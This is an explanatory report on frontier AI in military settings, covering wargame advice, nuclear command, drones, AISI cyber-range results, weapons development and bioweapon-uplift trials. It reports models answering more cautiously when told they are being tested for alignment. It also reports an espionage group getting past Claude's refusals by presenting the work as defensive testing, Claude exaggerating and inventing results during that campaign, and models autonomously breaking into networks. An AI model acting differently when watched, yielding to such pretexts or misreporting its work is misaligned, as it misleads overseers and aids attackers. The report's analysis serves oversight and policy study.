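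Models also answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was about 21. It fell to about 7 when he added a sentence saying that the models were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score went down. The models also appeared to weigh the factors differently. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, but civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 once it was included. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, but a defense ministry that announces its safety test in the prompt may get more cautious answers than its staff will get later.

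These studies provide little evidence about what happens when a person reads the model's advice. A leader has other advisers and information the model lacks, and may ignore its advice. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Jensen and colleagues summarize, compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario and found that the models could be more aggressive. A more useful experiment would compare recommendations from two groups of experienced staff officers, only one of which could consult a model.

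The games suggest that a staff consulting a model about a crisis should ask several times, in different words, and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from a network for young nuclear specialists at the British defense institute RUSI, argues that AI is more useful for exploring how a crisis might unfold than for making decisions. Varied answers are less of a problem in that role, because the staff wants to see many possible paths.

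### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China both say that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi affirmed this together in November 2024. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues listed seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made such a commitment in some form. China also has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but that policy only limits when China would use them, and a machine making the decision could in principle follow it.

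A promise that humans will make the final decision does not settle what AI may do beforehand. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further than the joint statement with China and promised a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it out. But that human may still depend on software for information. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the services. The strategy relies on AI to sort and analyze incoming information, and one of its aims is to connect nuclear command and communications to the same network. If a model wrongly summarized an ambiguous radar track as an attack, the president would still make the decision, but on the basis of false information.

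People do not always catch such errors. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot air defense batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. It also warns that peacetime data differ from crisis data. Software that has learned from normal activity may be least reliable when both sides have put their forces on alert. The current commitments usefully rule out a machine that launches on its own, but they do much less to protect against bad information.

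### What an autonomous weapon does on board

Few drones select and attack targets entirely on their own. More often, software takes over one function at a time, as in small attack drones of the kind used in Ukraine.

The drone must first navigate, usually by satellite signals and a pilot's radio link, but jamming can block both. Software can instead estimate the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored images. Near the front, a recognition model scans for shapes that resemble vehicles. Maven does much the same with satellite photographs, but the drone's model uses images from a cheap camera and works without an analyst.

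Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of a drone's flight, where jamming is often strongest and the ground can block the radio signal. The pilot still chooses the target by marking a vehicle on the screen, and the software then keeps it in the center of the image and steers toward it even if the link breaks. This function has spread widely in Ukraine because it solves the immediate problem of lost signals. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This wartime estimate isn't based on controlled trials, but a far smaller gain would still justify adding a cheap module. In July 2025, the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract.

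Coordination is the least mature of these functions. A swarm is a group of drones that divide tasks among themselves, so one person can direct many. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. One scouted while the other two worked out which would attack first. Groups of this size are useful, but far smaller than the hundreds of drones that the word "swarm" suggests.

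The most advanced American flight tests have used a larger aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. In 2023, AI software flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but, according to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did not have to take over during the dogfights. The software had learned from many simulated fights in which it was rewarded for good maneuvers. It was very good at this one task but could not do unrelated ones, such as writing a memo.

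### Why the models are small

A drone cannot carry the hardware needed to run a frontier model. A frontier model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 500 gigabytes and need a rack of chips that draw a lot of power. A recognition model with 10 million weights takes up 10 megabytes and can run on a board the size of a playing card.

If the drone sent its pictures to a frontier model in a data center, it would depend on the radio link that jamming cuts. It could also lose its target while waiting for an answer. A drone flying at 20 meters per second travels 40 meters in two seconds, and a moving truck may have left the picture by then. Engineers also want a component that does the same thing every time and that they can test against a fixed set of conditions. The drone destroys itself on impact, so any money spent on its computer is lost after one flight.

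Engineers can use frontier models to write and test drones' guidance software, which may shorten the time needed to counter a new kind of jamming. A headquarters can use one to turn an order into routes and tasks for a hundred drones, and to revise the plan when some are lost. Fujimoto and Benz report that defense contractors have built command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. They think frontier models will probably be built into such tools. Small onboard programs would still have to keep the drones from colliding, which requires reacting within a fraction of a second.

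Small recognition models and the chips that run them are widely available, which weakens the claim that a state must control frontier development to have autonomous weapons or to keep them from others. A government that took over every American frontier developer would gain little that helps a drone hit a truck, and it would not stop a rival from building such drones. For the same reason, Anthropic's ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons does not prevent the Pentagon from building them with other software.

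The claim is stronger for large fleets. If a frontier model let one side rewrite its drones' software in a day while the other needed a month, or direct thousands of vehicles with a small staff, losing access to the model in wartime would weaken that side. This gives a government reason to want assured access, which it can seek by contract while the developer stays private. Governments mainly worried that machines will kill without human approval can regulate the weapons directly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024), whose proposals Fujimoto and Benz summarize, recommend a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of humans, agreed definitions of levels of autonomy, and more openness about the systems that armed forces plan and deploy. A government could adopt all of these without intervening in a frontier developer.

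## Cyber operations

A cyber operation involves getting into someone else's computers to copy data or interfere with their operation. A drone needs only a small recognition model to hit a truck, but in cyber operations the newest frontier models succeed where models a few months older fail. Frontier models are good at this work largely because it consists of reading and writing code, a skill that developers build into them for paying civilian customers.

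### From a flaw to an effect

Suppose an intelligence agency wants the design files of a foreign shipyard. It first looks for a flaw in a program or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. A flaw that even the program's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. The agency uses the flaw to enter the network, probably through an unimportant machine such as a front-desk computer. It then moves toward the designers' machines, gaining permissions on the way. The last step is the effect, which in this case is copying the files but for a saboteur might be stopping the cranes. The intruders try to stay hidden throughout, since defenders who notice them can lock them out.

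Models now do some of the work at every stage of a cyber operation, but the evidence is uneven, though strong for finding flaws. Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic said that the organizations using Mythos for defense had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. That is the company's own count, but government testers have also measured related skills and movement through a network.

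The evidence of AI models' ability in cyber operations is weakest for evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model completed all of the firm's network-attack exercises. On evasion, the model scored 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Last Ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

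According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI then received a later checkpoint, a version of Mythos Preview saved after further training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could be due to chance. But the later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that involves industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished that range.

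AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

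The exact rate is uncertain. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set is too easy to show the model's limit. For most tasks, experts estimated how long a human would take instead of measuring it. AISI also capped how much text a model could process per task, which makes the scores comparable over time but understates what recent models can do. Still, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when AISI left out any single model.

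### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberate weaknesses, unlike The Last Ones. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

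On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure problem, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The fastest run took five hours, the figure used in many headlines. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received only the goal. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

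Several conditions made the task easier. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, although they still had no login details, so the result is little evidence of whether they could gain entry from outside. The error presumably helped GPT-5.6 Sol too, so it can't explain why the newer models did so much better. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature, and the software lacked updates from September onward. Most real companies have larger networks, with cloud services and actual employees.

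The most important omission from these tests is a human defender. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders, and The Last Ones had neither. A model also lost nothing by setting off an alarm on The Last Ones, whereas in a real company, an alarm in the second hour of a 15-hour operation could end it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency, cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

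OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off during the test, so the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with Astra. They better reflect what a military cyber unit could do with the refusals removed.

### High and Critical

OpenAI rates its own models' cyber skills. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only the goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level lower. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Astra became the first model at that level when OpenAI presented it on September 3, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, has the same rating.

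Irregular's test seems to contradict this, because GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against the firm's fully hardened targets. Part of the explanation may be that "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Zero Energy is hardened by AISI's standards, yet it has no security team. A developer that rates its own model also has to decide before release, often from incomplete tests. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out the higher level. The rating is a judgment about what precautions to take and doesn't establish that Astra can break into any particular ministry.

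### Attacks outside the laboratory

The first well-documented case of a model running most of a real operation predates all of these models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used the company's coding agent, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to spy on about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to the company's account, as summarized in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

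The operators got around Claude's refusals by presenting the work as defensive testing. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It surveyed the targets, found security flaws, moved through networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote reports on its own activity. People stepped in at only a few decision points. But Claude exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

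Anthropic's official disclosure is stronger evidence than an anonymous leak, but it is still one company's account of its own product. The attribution to China and the share of work done by Claude are Anthropic's estimates. Independent analysts noted that the operators' tools were simple and mostly free to download. The novelty was the number of targets that a few people could attack at once.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Some of them shut down services or gave the attackers a foothold. The attacks used old weaknesses, and the AI tools did nothing that ordinary attackers could not already do, but they worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply. In late November, an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work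 and Pensions, which pays British benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The investigation is not finished, and the government has not named the tools or the attackers.

Most intruders don't need a highly capable model. In the NCSC's annual report, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began through four familiar routes, such as deceptive emails and misused accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. A cheaper model may be enough against a careless organization. A military trying to enter a rival's command network faces a much harder target, and Zero Energy suggests the latest model makes a large difference there.

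### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

No official has publicly confirmed that the NSA uses Mythos against foreign networks. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and some are much stronger than others.

The claim that the NSA has Anthropic's Mythos Preview model is fairly well supported. In April 2026, the news site Axios cited two sources who said the NSA was using the model, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Axios also reported that British intelligence services had access through AISI. By early June, the Financial Times had reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model and guide its use. The NSA declined to confirm or deny this, and Anthropic did not comment.

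The Financial Times also reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, but the claim about China is weaker than many headlines suggested. In TechSpot's summary of the report, one person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the NSA had used it in a live operation or whether the engineers were helping with one. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as targets, but the article says only that Mythos could be used there. In August, the Russian news story *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) claimed that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. No official source has confirmed that either.

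The reports are plausible because the NSA breaks into foreign networks and would want the best available tool. For the same reason, the agency would probably stay silent whether or not the reports were true.

### One skill for attack and defense

In a cyber operation, a model's output can be the attack itself, whereas a targeting staff with an excellent model still needs satellites, aircraft and missiles. A thousand attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's would cost $168,000, at $168 each. Real networks would be harder to attack, and each attempt might cost far more, but the attacker would still need no factory and few supplies that an inspector could count.

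Models also gain this skill without any military asking for it. AISI compared its cyber trend with work by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a software task models can complete. METR's results imply that this length doubles every 4.2 months, close to AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks. A developer that makes its model better at finding and repairing errors in a bank's software will usually make it better at finding flaws in a water utility's. Further training can also raise cyber skill without a new model name, as the later Mythos checkpoint shows, so a government that tests a model only once may be relying on an outdated result.

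Defenders and attackers both start by asking a model to find flaws, which defenders then fix and attackers exploit. AISI, for example, describes in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* how it had frontier models search its own cloud systems for weaknesses. Removing a model's ability to find flaws would also take it away from defenders such as hospitals and banks.

Developers try to control who uses their models' cyber capabilities and how. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

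It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders know their own systems and may get a model before the public does, but they have to patch every machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. If a flaw affects 10,000 hospitals and 95 percent of them patch it within a month, 500 are still vulnerable. The advantage of early access is also temporary. The NCSC estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the frontier. On that estimate, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

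Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a July 2026 test, Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. On 41 flaws in a widely used browser component, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average. Attackers can thus already download a model that sometimes takes over a weakly defended network, but the closed models were still far ahead on the hardest work. A state that wants that lead has to keep getting new models as they come out, because a model it acquires today will be ordinary within a year. A cyber command therefore has a stronger reason than a drone unit to seek assured access.

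### Whether a company now matches a state agency

The NSA's own tests provide the clearest support for the idea that a private company holds the capability of a state agency. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive Systems 'in Hours'* (2026), the agency reportedly found several weaknesses in its own systems while testing Mythos. The agency probably had knowledge and access that an outsider would lack, so "hacked" is an overstatement. But if the report is right, the model found weaknesses that some of the most experienced specialists in the world had missed. OpenAI's models also went beyond simulations when they broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

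Woodward and Rogoyski give a reason for caution about such claims: developers need enormous investment, and announcing that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. This is a fair objection to a company's own count of flaws, but it applies less to AISI, which built its ranges and scored the attempts itself.

Finding flaws is only part of what a signals intelligence agency does. The NSA also taps undersea cables and has secret arrangements with companies. It knows details about its targets, such as which engineer at a shipyard handles the drawings, and it has legal authority for acts that would be crimes if Anthropic's staff committed them. It may want to remain inside a network for years, while the longest median run in the Zero Energy test lasted less than two days. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people managed the operation and checked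 the results.

A frontier developer probably matches or exceeds a state agency at finding flaws quickly and in large numbers, but there is no public evidence that it matches one at running a long, hidden operation. Several developers can do this work, and open models follow within months, so no single company is likely to keep the advantage for long. For now, Anthropic and its partners know about thousands of flaws, some of them presumably still unrepaired. Intelligence agencies have traditionally collected such knowledge in secret and kept some of it for their own attacks. A foreign agency that stole a developer's records of unrepaired flaws could use them immediately, without running a model.

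## Weapons research and development

How much AI speeds up a weapons program depends on how much of the program happens on computers. A cyber unit can use a software flaw almost as soon as a model finds it, but after a model designs a better missile, people still have to build it, test it and train crews to fire it.

### The stages of a weapons program

Suppose a navy wants a faster anti-ship missile than its current one. The program begins with a concept stage, in which officials settle the missile's range, speed and cost. A language model can summarize the files on enemy ships and earlier missiles and draft several options. But officials have to agree on one and the legislature has to fund it, which may take longer than the analysis.

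When engineers design a missile, software can propose thousands of shapes for the air intake in the time an engineer takes to draw one. But the software learns what works from records of past designs, and governments keep many of those records secret, so a commercial model has probably not been trained on them.

To simulate the missile's flight, engineers divide its shape into a mesh of small cells and calculate how air and heat move between them. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of research goals for a US government AI program, proposes AI tools that turn written requirements into simulation inputs, build the meshes and pick out the results that most need an expert's attention. Machine-learning programs can also estimate the outcome of a new simulation from earlier ones. These estimates are least reliable for designs unlike anything in the earlier data, such as an unusually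 fast missile for a navy.

Faster missiles get hotter, so they may need new materials. AI can narrow a long list of candidate alloys to a few, but engineers still have to make those alloys and test samples under heat, tension and vibration until they break.

In flight testing, AI can suggest which tests would be most informative and sort the data quickly afterward. It cannot free a test range that another program has booked or shorten a five-year storage trial. Engineers may also have to return to the design stage after a failed test.

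The Department of Energy names large metal castings and forgings as a key bottleneck in weapons development. Software can help a foundry spot bad castings sooner, but if only one foundry in the country can make a missile part, that foundry's capacity still limits how many missiles the navy gets.

In fielding, the last stage, a language model can draft manuals and training exercises, but crews still have to practice and ports have to build safe storage.

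### What faster design is worth

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that goes faster and s is how many times faster it goes. Suppose the missile program would take ten years, and design work makes up 40 percent of it. If AI does that work ten times faster, design takes 0.4 years instead of four. The other six years stay the same, so the program takes 6.4 years, an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times.

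A better model would not help much more. If it did the design work twenty times faster instead of ten, the program would take 6.2 years, about ten weeks less. Even if design were instant, the other work would still take six years.

Raising p makes a much larger difference, as these figures for the same ten-year program show.

| Share of work accelerated | Time if that work goes ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Time if that work is instant |
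|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4 years | 1.6 | 6 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 2.2 | 4 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 95% | about 1.5 years | 6.9 | 6 months |

Automated laboratories, where robots prepare and measure samples while software chooses the next experiment, are one way to raise p. A robot running around the clock works 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a person on a 40-hour week. If materials work and testing take up another three years of the missile program, and automation makes them four times faster, they would take nine months. Together with the faster design work, this shortens the program to 4.15 years, a speed-up of 2.4. This estimate is optimistic because laboratory robots can run many small experiments but cannot carry out the missile's flight tests.

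The Department of Energy hopes that AI will cut the development of weapon components and systems "from years to months". This may be realistic for a component that now takes two years. To finish a whole ten-year program in less than a year, AI would have to speed up more than 90 percent of the work, even if the sped-up work then took almost no time.

The formula assumes that the stages happen one after another and that the amount of work stays the same, but real programs can break both assumptions. Engineers may order forgings before the design is complete. Good simulations may make some tests unnecessary, which would save more time than the formula predicts. A design that no engineer fully understands could require extra tests. Managers may also use the time saved to try more designs and produce a better missile on the original date. AI research has fewer physical steps than weapons development,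 so automation could speed it up more.

### Aires Tide

The clearest public example of AI use in a nuclear weapons program is Aires Tide, an 11-foot test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, designed it with AI and supercomputers and 3D-printed it.

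NNSA (2026) announced that Aires Tide was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Trade press reports imply that development was only about five times faster, since the team took five months to do a job that normally takes about two years, according to 3Dnatives (2026). Aerospace Testing International dates those five months from October 2025 to March 2026, so they do not include the drop tests in Utah in May, one of which used a half-scale version.

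Neither ratio shows what AI contributed, because the team changed its design method and its manufacturing method at the same time. 3D printing avoids much of the wait for specialized tools and outside suppliers, and it might account for most of the gain. The team also skipped the slowest parts of a weapons program, because the vehicle contains no warhead that has to work after decades in storage and the NNSA did not have to build hundreds of vehicles.

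Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, acknowledges in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that warheads take years to develop and that no single technology is likely to change that. He still wants AI to help the United States field tailored nuclear weapons quickly, and argues that this ability would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons of their own. But a rival that cannot match American speed might instead build more warheads in advance.

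### Frontier models in the weapons laboratories

The design program behind Aires Tide was a commercial frontier model, which Williams does not name. He says the developer licensed it to the government laboratories with safeguards set up for national security work. It ran on classified computers disconnected from outside networks, so only the US government could see its output.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the NNSA's laboratories share. An OpenAI representative had brought the model's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to a Vox article that van der Weij quotes in an online post. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that researchers were using Venado at the time to study how plutonium ages. How much o3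 added to that research is not public.

A laboratory that holds a model's weights on its own disconnected machine has nearly assured access to that version, because the developer cannot monitor its use or switch it off remotely. But the laboratory needs the developer's cooperation to get a successor, and by late 2026 o3 was far behind the frontier.

Williams worries about falling behind in this way. The NNSA led the world in buying supercomputers for 30 years because it had to model nuclear explosions, but he said in mid-2026 that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI, where industry spends far more. A system that takes five to seven years to buy is out of date when it arrives. The NNSA has responded by setting up a cloud service with Amazon, its first with agency-wide approval to handle secret and restricted data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset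 protection amid Genesis Mission*. Restricted data is the Atomic Energy Act's category for nuclear weapons information.

Much of the laboratories' AI work does not need a frontier model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has run a project called Vidya since 2019, in which physicists and programmers build specialized tools from open-source machine-learning software. The tools help with weapon design and decisions about the existing stockpile. They can learn from sparse data and account for the laws of physics.

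A frontier model has a clearer advantage in programming and in reading large collections of old reports. Researchers at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, used Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates and improves variations of existing code, to speed up scientific software. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said work that could take months or years took days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Experts still had to test and review the code before anyone could use it. Hernandez was describing certain optimization tasks, which may be only a small part of a project's total work.

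### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' AI work is now part of the Genesis Mission, a larger program that Trump launched on November 24, 2025. The White House's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the program to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a single platform, and to train scientific models and AI agents on it. The order also gave the department 240 days to review which federal laboratories and factories could carry out experiments and manufacturing under AI control, the physical work that limits the missile program.

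Seven of Genesis's first 26 research challenges dealt with nuclear weapons and national security, although officials usually describe it as a science program, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Several are defensive, such as tracing smuggled nuclear material to its source. Others aim to speed up weapons work, such as by improving the handoff from the laboratories that design warheads to the plants that make them. Three of the 33 challenges on the expanded list concern the design, materials or testing of weapons.

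The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). This total is a poor measure of its weapons work, because even the projects at weapons laboratories may be civilian. Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

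Old data are one of the main obstacles. Many historical records exist only as handwritten notes, printed pages or photographs, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*. The Department of Energy plans to digitize more than eight decades of nuclear weapons test records for use in simulations, Power Magazine reports. For now, the Genesis Mission will get no new data from nuclear explosions. Scientists can still make X-ray films of mock materials as they implode, but only at a few facilities. In its list of challenges, the department attributes slow weapons work partly to experimental facilities that can run only a limited number of tests.

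Money is another obstacle. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. Yet by late November 2026, Congress had not passed the program's budget for the fiscal year that began in October. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, said preparing data for AI still required a huge effort and upgrades to scientific instruments were unfinished.

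Comparing Genesis to the Manhattan Project is misleading in one respect, because Genesis depends on models that companies developed for civilian customers, whereas the Manhattan Project built its own bombs and factories under government command.

### Detecting questions about nuclear weapons

The NNSA wants models to help its scientists design weapons but refuse to help the public do so. In April 2024, its experts began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment because the questions and answers might be secret.

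Companies have trouble filtering information they are not allowed to see. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could share with the company. Anthropic used it to train a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

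In tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Its overall accuracy, which also counts the harmless conversations it classified correctly, was 96 percent, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Anthropic tested the classifier on made-up prompts. Real traffic is harder because dangerous questions are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, 10 million conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A test would need thousands of harmless prompts to measure an error rate that low. In remarks quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic scanning Claude chats for DIY nuke queries*, Anthropic said that the classifier works well on real conversations but wrongly flagged some about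 news from the Middle East.

The company planned to share its method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Like any monitoring by a developer, the method does not cover people who run a model from downloaded or stolen weights. It also does not address the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, which is getting enriched uranium or plutonium.

### Biological and chemical weapons

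Public evidence about AI and biological weapons mostly concerns novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They attempted tasks resembling the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no instruction in biology. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

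Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and one more or one fewer success would have changed either group's rate by 1.3 percentage points.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Among people with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues combined the results after the trial, they estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so the models may have made success less likely.

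The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Yet frontier models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so high scores on these tests do not show that a model can teach a beginner to do the work.

Developers have to decide on precautions before this kind of evidence exists. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. The trial's main result suggests that models of that generation were less useful to novices than such decisions might imply. But Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out such help, and even a small rise in the success rate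 could justify precautions if one success might kill thousands of people. The trial also provides little evidence about models released since then or people who work as a team, and none about chemical weapons, because it did not cover chemistry.

Unlike a novice, a state program already employs virologists or chemists, who know how to grow cells and can tell when a model recommends the wrong material. A model would help them only if it did their work faster or solved problems that they cannot, and the trial measured neither. Even if a model did speed up their research, the program would still need time for testing and production, as the missile program does.

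There is little public evidence about state programs, partly because treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so any state developing them has to do so in secret. Legitimate research could also help such a program. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Lawrence Livermore, told Scientific American that faster science under Genesis could reveal ways to make biological weapons. He suggested spending some of Genesis's resources on countermeasures and on protecting its results from hackers. A developer's safeguards would hinder a state less than they would hinder a novice, since a state has programmers who could remove them from an open-weight model.

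## Whether AI could give one state a decisive advantage

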